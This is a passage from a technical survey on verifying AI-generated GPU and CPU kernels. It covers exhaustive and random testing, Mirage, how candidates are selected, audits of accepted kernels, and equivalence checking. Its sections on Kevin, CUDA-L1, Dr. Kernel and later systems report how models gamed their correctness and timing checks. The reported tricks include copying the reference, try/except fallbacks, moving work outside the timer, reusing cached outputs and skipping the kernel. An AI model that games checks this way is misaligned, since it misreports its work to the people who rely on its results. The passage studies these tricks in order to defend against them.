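Some functions have so few possible inputs that a tester can try them all. An fp16 number has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible bit patterns, and an fp32 number has about 4.3 billion. Zimmermann (2020), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single Precision*, ran one-input functions from the GNU and Intel mathematical libraries on all 4,278,190,080 finite fp32 values and compared the results with those from MPFR, a library that guarantees correct rounding. The compiler project LLVM has a similar test that runs its vectorized exponential function on every 32-bit pattern.

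Exhaustive testing also works for activation functions such as ReLU and GELU, which process each number separately. Three tensors of the size used in KernelBench's ReLU task can hold every fp32 bit pattern, so an exhaustive test needs fewer runs than the five random ones, and it would expose the ReLU shortcut. Inputs between 0 and 1 cover only about a quarter of the finite fp32 values, however many a tester draws.

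Testing every input value can still miss errors in partly filled blocks, so the tester also has to check that the kernel applies the same function at every position and size.

The number of combinations grows quickly with more inputs. Two fp16 numbers have about 4.3 billion combinations. Two fp32 numbers have 2^64, which would take 213 days to test at a trillion per second, and one row of KernelBench's softmax task has 2^12,582,912 possible values. Because testing every combination is impractical for two-input functions and wider formats, *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Extended Double and Quadruple Precision* searches for the largest error it can find in those cases, which gives only a lower bound on the true maximum.

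### Polynomials that agree at a random point

Testing can also come close to proof when the tester knows what kind of function the candidate computes. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable can agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots. The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* extends this to any number of variables. Let f be a polynomial of total degree d that isn't identically zero, and choose each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S. Then

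P(f = 0) ≤ d / |S|

where |S| is the number of elements in S. To compare two polynomials, a tester applies the lemma to their difference.

For example, suppose a program should compute (x + y)² but computes x² + y². The difference is 2xy, which has degree 2. If x and y are random whole numbers from 0 to 999, the lemma limits the chance of a false pass to 2/1000, or 0.2%. Two independent tests reduce it to at most four in a million. The lemma gives a minimum for p, which the earlier calculation lacked. Here, any wrong polynomial of degree 2 or less fails on at least 99.8% of the inputs.

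Each output of a matrix product is a polynomial of degree 2. In the KernelBench task where each output sums 131,072 products, a tester could draw inputs at random from the 23 whole numbers between −11 and 11. Fp32 arithmetic is exact for sums this small, so the tester can require identical outputs. One test misses a wrong polynomial with probability at most 2/23, and five independent tests all miss it with probability at most about five in a million.

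That is a much stronger result than five ordinary passes, but it depends on the candidate computing a polynomial of degree 2 or less. A kernel that branches on its input values doesn't compute such a polynomial, and it could be wrong at only a single input. Testing with small whole numbers also hides rounding errors.

The lemma concerns exact equality, so it doesn't apply when a test allows small differences. On KernelBench's inputs, Kimi K2.6's hinge-loss kernel and its reference both compute polynomials. A random test in exact arithmetic would almost certainly distinguish them, but the difference falls within the test's tolerance.

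### How Mirage tests programs

*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to a wider class of programs. It searches through many rewrites of a tensor program and uses random tests to discard those that aren't equivalent to the original. On six common neural-network components, its kernels ran 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as the best existing ones.

The tests use *finite fields*, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime, instead of floating-point numbers. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 × 5 = 15 becomes 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Every operation is exact, including division by anything except zero, so the order of additions doesn't matter and the tests need no tolerance.

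Exponentials require a second prime. Mirage picks primes P and Q such that Q divides P − 1, then replaces eˣ with ωˣ, where ω is a number whose Qth power is 1 modulo P. If P = 7 and Q = 3, ω can be 2, because 2³ = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. The rule eˣ · eʸ = eˣ⁺ʸ still holds. If x and y are both 2, the left side is 4 × 4 = 16, which is 2 modulo 7. The right side is 2⁴, and because the exponent 4 is 1 modulo 3, it becomes 2¹, which is also 2.

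Mirage therefore tracks each number modulo both primes, but an exponential has a value only modulo P. The program can't use that value as an exponent again. For this reason, Mirage's guarantee covers only what Wu and colleagues call *LAX* programs, which satisfy two conditions:

- They contain only division, exponentiation and operations that are linear in each input separately, such as matrix multiplication.
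- No path from an input to an output contains more than one exponentiation.

Equivalent LAX programs always pass. If two programs differ, one test misses the difference with probability at most about 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of exponential terms in the formula for their difference. With ten terms, a single test could miss the difference 90% of the time, and reducing that probability to one in a million takes about 130 tests. The theorem also requires Q to be larger than dk⁴, where d is the highest degree of the polynomials involved.

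The Mirage implementation doesn't meet these conditions in general. It runs one test, using P = 227 and Q = 113, the largest suitable pair whose product fits in a 16-bit integer. With Q = 113, the theorem stops applying at four exponential terms, and the denominator of a softmax over 1,000 numbers has 1,000. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong programs could pass, but say they hadn't seen it happen. They planned to add a test with the full guarantee for the final program.

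The guarantee doesn't cover floating-point GPU code, because Mirage tests a mathematical description of the computation. The two variance formulas, for example, are equal in a finite field, so Mirage would correctly treat them as algebraically equivalent, but in fp32 one of them can return 0 when the variance is 1. After the equivalence test, Mirage also plans memory use and places barriers between threads, so a mistake in those steps could still produce a faulty kernel.

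The random tests also don't support operations that compare numbers, because numbers modulo 7 have no meaningful order. ReLU, for example, depends on whether its input is negative, but −1 and 6 are the same number modulo 7. The same problem rules out taking a maximum or branching on whether one value is larger than another.

### Choosing the fastest candidate

An optimizer that keeps the fastest of many passing candidates favors false acceptances that skip work. If a share f of candidates are false acceptances, and these always look fastest, the winner among m candidates is wrong with probability

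1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

| Candidates | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

With 100 candidates, a correctness check with 1% false acceptances therefore results in a wrong winner 63% of the time. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) generated 128 kernels per task in its main evaluation and scored the fastest correct one. With 128 candidates and the same rate of false acceptances, the calculated chance of a wrong winner is 72%.

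The worst case is when incorrect kernels that pass the tests are faster than correct ones, because selecting for speed then favors them. A kernel with the wrong padding value saves no time, so selection wouldn't favor it. If incorrect kernels that passed were no faster than correct ones, the selected kernel would be wrong about as often as any other accepted kernel.

Testing the winner again on new inputs corrects this problem with little extra computation. If the winner passes 299 fresh tests, the 1% limit applies to it as it would to any other kernel. Without a second round, a tester would need 757 tests per candidate to be 95% sure that none of the 100 candidates passes every test while failing on 1% or more of the distribution. Neither method detects faults that occur only outside the test distribution, so the second round should also use different input values and sizes.

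### Training a model on the check's verdict

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) uses this selection to train the model. The model writes kernels, a program scores them for correctness and speed, and training makes high-scoring kernels more likely. If a wrong kernel passes, the model learns to write more like it. Such kernels can also appear without RL training, as the 283× softmax kernel did.

A common training method, GRPO, compares kernels written for the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each kernel's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that kernel. If one kernel in a group of 16 passes and the other 15 get zero, the passing kernel's advantage is √15, or 3.87, however small its reward. If half the group passes with equal rewards and the rest get zero, each passing kernel's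 advantage is 1.

Baronio and colleagues used this method, with a reward of 0.3 plus the speedup for each correct kernel. Suppose a group has seven failures, eight correct kernels that match PyTorch's speed, and one false acceptance that appears 100 times as fast. These are the calculated advantages, with and without a cap on the speedup:

| Kernels | No cap | Speedup capped at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven failures | −0.29 | −0.96 |
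| Eight correct kernels | −0.23 | 0.50 |
| One false acceptance | 3.87 | 2.75 |

Without a cap, training discourages the correct kernels almost as much as the failed ones. The cap fixes that, but training still most strongly encourages the incorrect kernel that passed the tests.

### Kevin and CUDA-L1

Kevin is a 32-billion-parameter model that Baronio and colleagues trained on 180 KernelBench tasks. In their early experiments, a smaller model often copied the PyTorch reference, inherited from it, or wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back to PyTorch after an error. These programs returned correct outputs but contained no useful kernel. Because the smaller model rarely wrote a working kernel, they were probably the only programs in their group of samples to earn a reward.

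The researchers switched to a stronger base model and gave zero reward to code containing PyTorch's neural-network functions or the words "try", "except" or "pass". They also found that partly computed outputs could pass because of leftover memory, so they began running the candidate first.

After training, the share of test tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, and the average speedup from 0.53 to 1.10. The paper doesn't measure how much each countermeasure contributed.

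CUDA-L1 reports more ways that kernels got around the evaluation. In the first version, 82 of 250 kernels moved work to a part of the GPU's schedule that the timer didn't measure, which produced a false overall speedup of 18x. Other kernels reduced settings such as the batch size. Some stored each result under the memory address of its input, then returned the old result when a new input had the same address. The old result should have been wrong for the new input, but in a few cases it fell within the correctness check's tolerance.

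Li and colleagues corrected the timing and told the model not to reuse results or change settings. When a reward jumped, a second model checked the code for exploits, using the three most similar known cases as examples. They also limited normalized rewards to between −1.5 and 1.5. They justify the limit by calling a 1.5-fold speedup significant, but a normalized reward of 1.5 is 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

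The final system had an average speedup of 3.12. The paper gives no separate results for the countermeasures. It credits GitHub users with finding another exploit, in which a kernel postponed its calculation until the timing had ended.

### Dr. Kernel

As a countermeasure against cheating, the model AutoTriton received no reward for code without the marker that identifies a Triton kernel. It learned to include the marker, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Dr. Kernel* that it still cheated in about 10% of its answers to single-operation tasks, for example by never calling the kernel. In one example from their own later project, the code also skipped the real calculation in PyTorch's default training mode, which made it look faster.

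Liu and colleagues recorded which Triton kernels actually ran, in both training and evaluation mode, and rejected programs that ran none. As the model trained with this check, its rate of detected cheating on short sequences of operations fell from about 20% to 3%. The final model cheated on single operations in 1.7% of cases. Without the check, the share of correct kernels faster than PyTorch stopped improving after about 50 training steps.

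The 3% includes only cheating that the check can detect. A program passes this check if it runs any Triton kernel, even one that does almost nothing. In one case, the generated kernel took well under 1% of the GPU time, and PyTorch did the rest. The researchers then added a reward for the share of GPU time spent in generated kernels, which raised the number of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. None of this shows that the outputs are correct on untested inputs. A separate audit of the project's released data looked for incorrect outputs on such inputs.

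### Later training systems

Several other systems from 2026 use similar defenses. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) lists six exploits, including kernels that only copy a finished result, add zero to it or sit in a branch that never runs. The system traces the code to check whether it can reach a kernel, then uses GPT-5 to look for other tricks. Training raised the share of correct first attempts from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the paper doesn't report how well the defenses worked.

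Their correctness check accepts any absolute error below 0.001, so a tensor of zeros would pass for softmax over very long rows. Neither of their defenses tests for this kind of error.

*MusaCoder* (2026) treats an abnormally large speedup as a failure. This would reject many kernels that skip work, but it could also reject a real improvement over an inefficient reference, such as CUDA-L1's 64-fold speedup for multiplying by a diagonal matrix. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) caps the reward for speed at a 16-fold speedup. A kernel that fails any test earns no reward for speed and is penalized in proportion to the share of tests it fails.

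*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* describes RL with a much broader set of checks. A kernel gets a speed bonus only if it passes all of them. The paper concludes that a fast but wrong kernel can never outscore a correct one, but this holds only for wrong kernels that the checks catch.

The model proposed 320 edits to existing code, and 208 of them failed to apply because it couldn't reproduce the lines to be replaced. Another 23 failed during execution or in the test environment. Of the remaining 89, the checks rejected 37 as incorrect, and the 52 that passed were no faster than the original. When the model could change only launch settings that can't affect the result, it achieved a 1.167× speedup on long sequences.

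## How often accepted kernels turn out to be wrong

Researchers estimate how often a correctness check accepts wrong code by retesting accepted kernels more rigorously. Published rates range from under 10% to over 60%, mostly because researchers disagree about what counts as a wrong kernel, and partly because they use different denominators.

### An audit of 2,638 Triton kernels

Rishi Shah and Rishav Shrestha of the company E3A Healthcare audited kernels from the training data that the Dr. Kernel project released. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, they start from 8,920 examples, each ending in a Triton kernel that replaces a PyTorch module. They took the 3,134 kernels in seven classes of operation, such as matrix products, softmax and sums, and narrowed these down in three steps:

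1. 2,970 had a recorded speedup above zero, the release's only sign that a kernel had passed the project's own check.
2. 2,919 of those took a floating-point tensor as input, which the tests need.
3. 2,638 of those remained after the auditors dropped failures that they blamed on their own compiler or test environment.

A recorded speedup is only a rough sign that a kernel was accepted. When the auditors ran their copy of KernelBench's original check, with its tolerances of 10⁻², 166 of the 2,638 kernels failed.

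Each kernel then went through ten tests, which the paper calls gates. The full verifier has twelve, but this collection has no gradients and no compiled resource data for the other two to examine. A test's failure rate leaves out kernels to which it didn't apply:

| What the kernel must do | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Return NaN and infinities where the reference does | 868 | 34.2% |
| Match the reference on varied inputs, from zeros to 10⁶ | 608 | 23.6% |
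| Match at new shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keep an fp32 running total when given fp16 inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Keep reordered sums within the √N bound | 351 | 13.7% |
| Match in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Treat subnormals (the tiniest numbers a format can hold) as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
| Match on inputs built to expose a bad order of additions | 136 | 5.3% |
| Return identical bits in five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
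| Leave the output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| Compute correct gradients | Not tested | |
| Stay within the GPU's hardware limits | Not tested | |

In all, 1,639 kernels (62.1%) failed at least one test. The paper's headline figure counts only the 1,043 kernels (39.5%) with a fault that involves no tolerance, so an overly tight threshold can't explain those faults.

Shah and Shrestha also compared their verdicts with those of KernelBench's original check:

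| | Passed the audit | Failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Passed KernelBench's check | 985 | 1,487 |
| Failed KernelBench's check | 14 | 152 |

Of the kernels that passed KernelBench's check, 60% failed the audit. With KernelBench's current tolerances, 1,263 kernels, or about 57% of those that passed, still failed the audit.

If one test is simply stricter than another, every kernel that fails the looser test also fails the stricter one, so all the disagreements go the same way. The paper wrongly argues that they would go in both directions, and so treats the lopsided split, 1,487 against 14, as evidence of a blind spot in the usual check. The split shows that the audit requires more than the usual check, but whether the extra requirements are reasonable depends on what they are.

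### What the 39.5% consists of

The headline figure covers five kinds of fault: 868 kernels turned a NaN or infinity into an ordinary number, 126 gave output that varied between runs, 62 failed to run, 25 reused an output buffer and 16 caused a CUDA error. Some kernels had more than one fault.

Without the test for non-finite values, the count falls from 1,043 to 229 (8.7%). Some of these 229 kernels may do little harm, since users would notice a kernel that fails to run, and some of the 126 varying kernels may only reorder their additions. The 25 that reuse their output buffer are the clearest errors.

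The broader figure depends less on non-finite values. Without that test, 1,132 kernels (42.9%) still fail at least one other test. The paper doesn't report how many of these failed only at a new shape or only in half precision, cases some users would never need.

The 608 kernels that failed on varied inputs are probably the most relevant result for someone who uses a kernel at its original size and on finite numbers. One audited normalization kernel (RMSNorm) returned NaN when an input was 10⁶. The test uses a tolerance of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which a matrix product computed in TF32 could exceed even if the code is correct. That can't explain the overall result of 62.1%, which only falls to 61.9% when every matrix-product kernel is left out.

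Shah and Shrestha give another reduced figure, 54.7%, which they describe as the rate after removing every test whose results could be disputed over tolerance. But this rate still includes the tests on varied inputs and new shapes, which both use tolerances.

### Whether a kernel has to preserve NaN

A single ordinary instruction can make a kernel return a number where PyTorch returns NaN. For example, a kernel might multiply two matrices and then apply ReLU by taking the maximum of each result and 0. If a result is NaN, PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN, but CUDA's maximum function returns 0. The kernel then fails the audit, even though it is correct for every ordinary number. The paper doesn't report how many of the 868 failures arose this way.

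Replacing NaN with 0 counts as an error under the paper's view that a drop-in replacement must do whatever the PyTorch module does, including return NaN. NaNs also help developers notice other errors. Shah and Shrestha noticed two while developing their own kernels because later code passed the NaN along. In one, an exponent overflowed. In the other, a model's internal state grew at every step of a long sequence until it produced a NaN, around training step 250. A kernel that replaced the NaN with 0 would have let the training run continue on wrong numbers.

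However, a NaN in the input usually means that something has already gone wrong and no output can be useful. The auditors acknowledge that they test behavior the kernel's author "may never have intended to support." A finished model that never produces a NaN gives the same answers whether or not its kernels handle NaNs correctly. This argument is weaker for infinities, because some programs use them on purpose. Attention code often sets the scores of masked positions to −∞.

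Auditors have treated NaNs and infinities in the reference output in opposite ways. In *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues leave a comparison undecided if the reference output contains either, and count a NaN or infinity from the kernel as a failure only when the reference is finite. Most of the 868 kernels would probably not have failed their audit on this point.

The 39.5% therefore consists mainly of kernels that suppress a warning. That suppression matters a great deal to someone training a model, but the figure isn't the share of accepted kernels that give wrong answers on normal data.

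### Checks on the audit itself

A strict audit can also reject correct code. Shah and Shrestha wrote seven kernels as a control, and all seven passed. This is limited evidence that the audit accepts correct code, because they had used six of the seven to set the tolerances and had written all of them with the tests in mind. Kernels from an established library, written by programmers who had never seen the tests, would have been a better control.

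One of the seven failed at first because it didn't check that its inputs had matching numbers of channels, so it accepted a shape it should have rejected. The auditors added the check to both the kernel and its reference, after which the shape test no longer applied. The initial failure shows that the tests can find a real fault in careful work.

The auditors also wrote 19 deliberately broken kernels, including ones that returned their input, reused an old answer or worked at only one shape. The verifier rejected all 19.

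The comparison of 1,487 with 14 relies on the auditors' copy of KernelBench's check. To see whether the copy was faithful, the auditors ran KernelBench's original code on 1,030 of the kernels. The two gave the same result on 1,015, which is the 98.5% agreement that the paper reports. The copy was stricter in seven of the other cases and more lenient in eight. This agreement confirms that the copy is faithful, but it doesn't show whether the audit's ten tests are fair.

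That comparison probably used the current tolerance of 10⁻⁴, since the copy rejected 178 of the 1,030 kernels, more than the 166 it rejected in the whole collection at 10⁻².

The hand audit bears more directly on fairness. Shah and Shrestha, working without an outside reviewer, traced 31 kernels that KernelBench's check had passed and their own tests had failed. They judged 16 to be broken outright and 8 to have real errors that depend on the choice of tolerance. The other 7 were outside the audit's scope. They picked the 31 to cover every kind of failure, so the proportions can't be applied to all 1,487, but 7 out of 31 is a sizable share of doubtful cases.

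In a repeat of the audit on a sample of 300 kernels with an older version of PyTorch, 68.6% of the 245 kernels that remained after the same filters failed at least one test. The result doesn't depend on one software version, although the rate may shift by a few points.

### Several rates from one archive of CUDA kernels

Shah and Shrestha found far fewer problems in Sakana AI's archive of CUDA kernels, if precision tests are excluded. They tested 213 single-operation kernels that Sakana's system had marked as correct. All of them failed, mostly because the kernels handle only fp32 and some tests use half precision. Without the precision tests, 43 kernels (20.2%) failed.

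Of those 43, 37 failed at a new shape, and the other 6 failed only for other reasons. Only one kernel returned wrong values when tested on varied inputs. The paper doesn't list lost NaNs among the causes, so the fault behind most of the headline Triton result seems to be absent here.

Other researchers have sampled the same archive and arrived at different numbers. Zhu and colleagues used it to estimate that KernelBench overstates correctness by 31 points. In *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues examined 229 kernels from the archive. They reached a verdict on 174 that had passed KernelBench's check, and 86 of those (49%) failed the audit.

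The 49% is so high because the contract in *KernelAudit* requires a kernel to do its main computation itself instead of calling a library routine. A matrix multiplication kernel that calls cuBLAS fails even if every number it returns is right. To find such kernels, *KernelAudit* replaces the library routine's result with random noise and checks whether the final output changes. It also compares the names of the GPU programs that ran with a list of 23,666 names from NVIDIA's libraries.

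Li and colleagues note that the prompts that produced these kernels didn't generally forbid library calls. A rule against them makes sense for a benchmark that tests whether a model can write kernels, but a call to cuBLAS is usually harmless for a user who wants correct output.

Their results allow a separation of the two questions. They ran six existing correctness checks on kernels from Sakana's archive and from CUDA-L1, then audited what each check accepted. Three of the six compare outputs in much the same way at different tolerances:

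| Check | fp32 tolerance | Accepted kernels with a verdict | Any violation | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelGYM (Dr. Kernel's test program) | 10⁻² | 329 | 70.8% | 9.1% |
| KernelBench | 10⁻⁴ | 291 | 69.8% | 4.1% |
| robust-kbench | 10⁻⁵ | 277 | 69.7% | 4.0% |

Across all six checks, between 4.0% and 10.1% of accepted kernels gave wrong outputs. Tightening the tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ more than halved the rate, but tightening it further to 10⁻⁵ made almost no difference. The remaining errors must come from something other than tolerance, such as untested values or repeated calls. One kernel, for example, passed on its first call but failed on its second and third.

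These rates leave out kernels on which the audit reached no verdict. The whole study had 147 such kernels out of 716, and 91 of them came from CUDA-L1.

Two human annotators examined 120 kernels without seeing the audit's verdicts, under a rule that permits library calls if the code declares them. From their labels, Li and colleagues estimate that about 50% of the kernels that KernelBench's check accepted were faulty, compared with the audit's 70%. The audit had failed more than a third of the kernels that the annotators considered clean. The annotators didn't always agree with each other on what counts as a violation, and they labeled 29 of the 120 kernels differently.

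Such a strict audit can leave many tasks without an accepted kernel. Another experiment used five candidate kernels for each of 232 tasks, three of them usually written by Claude Opus 4.5. KernelBench's check selected a kernel for 183 tasks, and reviewers judged 35% of those kernels unsafe, a label that includes undeclared library calls. The audit selected a kernel for only 62 tasks, and one or two of those kernels were unsafe. It passed over most of the rest for lack of evidence, without finding anything wrong with them.

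### Accepted kernels inside full models

All these audits test one kernel at a time. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead puts accepted kernels into working models and checks the models' output. Its benchmark has 384 tasks from 47 model architectures: 108 single operations, 155 fused operations, 74 complete layers and the 47 full models. The larger pieces call the smaller ones.

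The study also provides the best evidence here on recent models. Five systems wrote the kernels: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the much smaller Dr. Kernel model, and KDA and AKO, which organize Claude Opus 5 into longer cycles of planning and revision. Together they spent about 6,900 hours on kernels for 11 of the 47 models.

The correctness check for single kernels is better than KernelBench's in several ways. It uses up to five sizes recorded from real runs of the models, draws three sets of inputs for each size, and skips any case in which the correct output is all zeros. But it is lenient in requiring only 99% of the output numbers to be within the tolerance. Claude Code's kernels passed on 131 of 132 targets.

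A kernel counted as a winner if it passed and was at least as fast as the one it replaced. When the researchers combined the winners by running each system's layers on its own lower-level kernels, 26 of the 71 winning layers (37%) stopped passing, including 13 of Codex's 18. The paper doesn't separate wrong values from crashes in this count. Many of the failures were avoidable. When the systems rewrote their layers on top of the finished lower-level kernels, 80 layers won, compared with 45 when the winners were first combined.

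Finally, Oliaro and colleagues put whole sets of winning kernels into the 11 models. Each of the five systems had two sets, one with kernels written independently and one with kernels written in sequence, which makes 110 trials. The kernels worked without changes in only 22 trials (20%).

### Setting a threshold by running the reference twice

A test on a full model needs its own definition of a correct output. Two correct runs of a language model can diverge, because a tiny rounding difference may change one word and then everything after it. So Oliaro and colleagues feed the text from the reference run to the modified model and count how often its top prediction for the next token differs from the one in the text. For other kinds of models, they use other measures, such as the distance between two images.

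To find out how much difference is normal, they run the unmodified reference a second time in a new process and make it compile everything again. They take the 95th percentile of the differences between the two runs as a threshold, g, with a minimum of 0.001. A request with difference d then gets the score

score = 1 if d ≤ g

score = (0.5 − d) / (0.5 − g) if d is between g and 0.5

score = 0 if d ≥ 0.5

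A set of kernels counts as correct for a model if its average score is at least 0.9.

For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, g was 0.018. If every request were affected equally, d could reach 0.066 before the average fell below 0.9, so a set of kernels could change the model's top choice for about one token in 15 and still count as correct. But after the researchers removed the faulty kernels, no working set changed more than 0.6% of Llama's top choices on average.

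The method needs a reference that varies a little from run to run. OpenFold3, which predicts protein shapes, gave identical output both times, so the variation had to come from changing a setting for how the GPU adds bf16 numbers.

### Crashes and wrong outputs

Most of the failed trials crashed rather than producing wrong output. In the per-model results, 72 of the 110 sets crashed, 15 ran but produced badly wrong output, and one ran but scored below 0.9. The wrong outputs included NaNs from a video model and images that showed only texture.

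The researchers removed the kernels responsible and tried again until a model worked or they reached a limit on attempts. Their counts of removed kernels, added up over all the systems, show the causes:

| Cause | Kernels removed |
|---|---|
| Crash during the run | 127 |
| Conflict with the compiler | 84 |
| Wrong output | 27 |
| Failure to load | 4 |
| Hang | 3 |

Many of the crashes happened at sizes the single-kernel check had never used. The compiler conflicts are interface failures. Some kernels called C++ code that PyTorch's compiler can't analyze, and others hard-coded a batch size that has to vary.

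The sets contained 1,560 kernels, counting a kernel once for each model that used it. Of these, 27 (1.7%) produced wrong outputs. The true number could be higher, because another 375 kernels were in sets for which the researchers never found a working combination, and a crash can hide a wrong answer that would have come later.

Sets of kernels can have a high failure rate even when single kernels have a low one. The average set had about 14 kernels. If each had an 89% chance of working, independently of the others, all 14 would work only about 20% of the time (0.89¹⁴).

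Speedups also shrank in whole models, partly because a model spends much of its time outside the kernels that improved most. Four of the five systems had average speedups of 1.6x to 6.6x on single kernels or layers. After the researchers removed the failing kernels, the average speedup for whole models ranged from 0.96x to 1.25x.

How a system organized its work made a large difference. KDA and Claude Code both used Claude Opus 5, but KDA added a planning stage and had GPT-5.6 Sol review the code. Ten of KDA's 22 kernel sets worked without changes, compared with 3 of 22 for Claude Code, and none of the kernels removed from KDA's sets had given wrong output. Claude Code had scored as well as KDA or better on single kernels.

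### Why the published rates differ

Side by side, the rates vary more within one study than between studies:

| Source | Counted out of | Counted as wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Contract-Grade Verifier* | 2,638 Triton kernels | Failure of any of ten tests | 62.1% |
| | The same kernels | A fault that involves no tolerance | 39.5% |
| | The same kernels | The same, ignoring NaN and infinity | 8.7% |
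| | 213 CUDA kernels | Failure of any test except precision | 20.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 291 kernels accepted by KernelBench | Any violation, including library calls | 69.8% |
| | The same kernels | Wrong output | 4.1% |
| Oliaro and colleagues | 110 sets of kernels | A crash or wrong output in a full model | 80% |
| | 1,560 kernels in those sets | Wrong output traced to the kernel | At least 1.7% |

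The collections also differ. Two date from 2025 and contain CUDA code for KernelBench tasks, while the Triton kernels come from a set of training examples. None of the collections is a random sample of the kernels people use, so no row gives a general error rate.

Some well-known figures use a denominator other than accepted kernels. Zhang and colleagues' 35 of 250 is a share of problems, and Sarkar's 9 of 24 is a share of deliberately broken kernels. Du and colleagues' 16.9% is the share of planted faults that KernelBench's check misses. That share rises to 27.8% for missing synchronization and 78.6% for lost precision.

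A share of missed faults becomes a share of wrong accepted kernels only if one also knows how often the model writes faulty code. Suppose a fraction q of its kernels are faulty, the check misses a fraction m of those, and it accepts every correct kernel. The share of accepted kernels that are wrong is then

qm / (qm + 1 − q)

With m = 16.9%, the same check gives very different results for strong and weak models:

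| Faulty kernels before the check | Wrong kernels among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 40% |

Recent models may be near the top of this table on simple tasks. When Du and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for optimized kernels on 60 random KernelBench problems, their tests found three faulty ones. One didn't compile, one crashed and one gave wrong values.

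The formula assumes that the check misses a model's faults as often as it misses the planted ones. This assumption fails when a model fits its code to the test, as GPT-5.5 did for ReLU. The check misses all faults of that kind, so m is 100% for them.

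## Test-based checking of optimized CPU code and repositories

CPU programs often return whole numbers, text or stored data, so a tester can require the optimized program's output to match the original's exactly. Testers mostly don't need to set a tolerance for rounding differences. Wrong code can still pass if the tests try too few inputs or leave some of the program's behavior unchecked.

### STOKE's two-stage check

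A *superoptimizer* searches for the fastest version of a piece of machine code instead of applying a compiler's fixed rules. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a superoptimizer that makes random changes, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two. STOKE keeps changes that lower a score based on errors and estimated running time. It sometimes keeps a change that raises the score, which helps it move past versions that no single change would improve.

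STOKE checks each candidate in up to two stages:

1. It runs the candidate on 32 test inputs, random by default, and counts the output bits that differ from the original's.
2. If no bits differ, it translates both programs into logical formulas and asks a theorem prover whether any starting state of the registers and memory would make their outputs differ.

If no such state exists, the programs are equivalent. Otherwise the candidate doesn't count as correct, and the prover returns an example of such a state. STOKE adds the example to the tests, so later candidates with the same fault fail in the first stage. The paper doesn't report how many candidates passed the tests but failed the proof. It reports only that a few failed proofs are enough to make the tests good predictors of the prover's result.

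Proofs alone would be too slow. STOKE could run fewer than 100 proofs per second, but almost 500,000 tests, which was enough to check about 15,000 candidates. A proof also gives only a yes or no, while tests give a count of wrong bits, which the search can use to tell which of two wrong programs is closer to correct.

Random tests alone would almost certainly accept wrong code for one of the paper's benchmark functions. The function takes four numbers, x, a, b and c, and returns b if x equals a, a if x equals c, and c otherwise. Random 32-bit numbers almost never match, so a program that always returns c has only about a one in 67 million chance of failing even one of 32 random tests. A prover can find the case x = a directly.

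STOKE's version of a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL library ran 1.6 times as fast as gcc's fully optimized code, and the prover confirmed that it was equivalent to the original. But STOKE can't handle loops. To keep proofs fast, it also treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown function that always gives the same output for the same inputs. The prover then can't use facts such as a × b = b × a, so it may fail to prove a correct program correct.

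### Vectorized loops checked with Alive2

To *vectorize* a loop is to rewrite it so that each instruction processes several array elements at once. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to do this for 149 loops written in C. They ran both versions of each loop on arrays of random numbers and compared the output arrays. With up to 100 attempts per loop, GPT-4 produced a version that passed this test for 125 of them.

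The researchers then used Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler's changes preserve a program's behavior. It turns the two versions into a formula, and a solver looks for an input on which the new version does something the original doesn't allow. These are the results for the 125 loops that passed the tests:

| Result | Loops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 57 | 45.6% |
| Refuted | 37 | 29.6% |
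| Undecided | 31 | 24.8% |

The paper gives a higher total of 61 refuted loops because it includes the 24 for which no attempt passed the tests.

Alive2 left loops undecided when it ran out of time or memory, or when the code used functions it doesn't model, so an undecided result isn't evidence that the code is wrong. It initially left 82 loops undecided. The researchers settled 51 of these by simplifying the problems, for example by unrolling the original loop in advance, and found 31 equivalent and 20 not equivalent. Another 31 loops remained undecided, so the share of wrong code among the 125 loops is between 30% and 54%, assuming the refutations are correct.

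Some refutations concern unusual conditions. One original loop reads array c only when the matching entry of b is zero or negative. GPT-4's version always reads eight entries of c and discards those it doesn't need. This is harmless when c is full length. But C lets a caller supply a shorter c if the original loop would never read the missing entries, and GPT-4's version could then read memory outside the array.

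The proofs are also conditional, because Taneja and colleagues assumed that different arrays don't overlap in memory and that the number of loop steps is a multiple of the vector length. One loop they list as proved runs only while at least eight elements remain, and the printed code doesn't handle the rest. With ten elements, it never computes the last two. GPU tests miss the same kind of error when every block is full.

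Alive2 also checked only one pass of each vectorized loop. The same printed code adds 16 to a set of multipliers between passes. If it added 15 instead, the first eight results would still be right, so a check of one pass would miss the error, but an ordinary test with 16 elements would catch it.

### SuperCoder relies on tests alone

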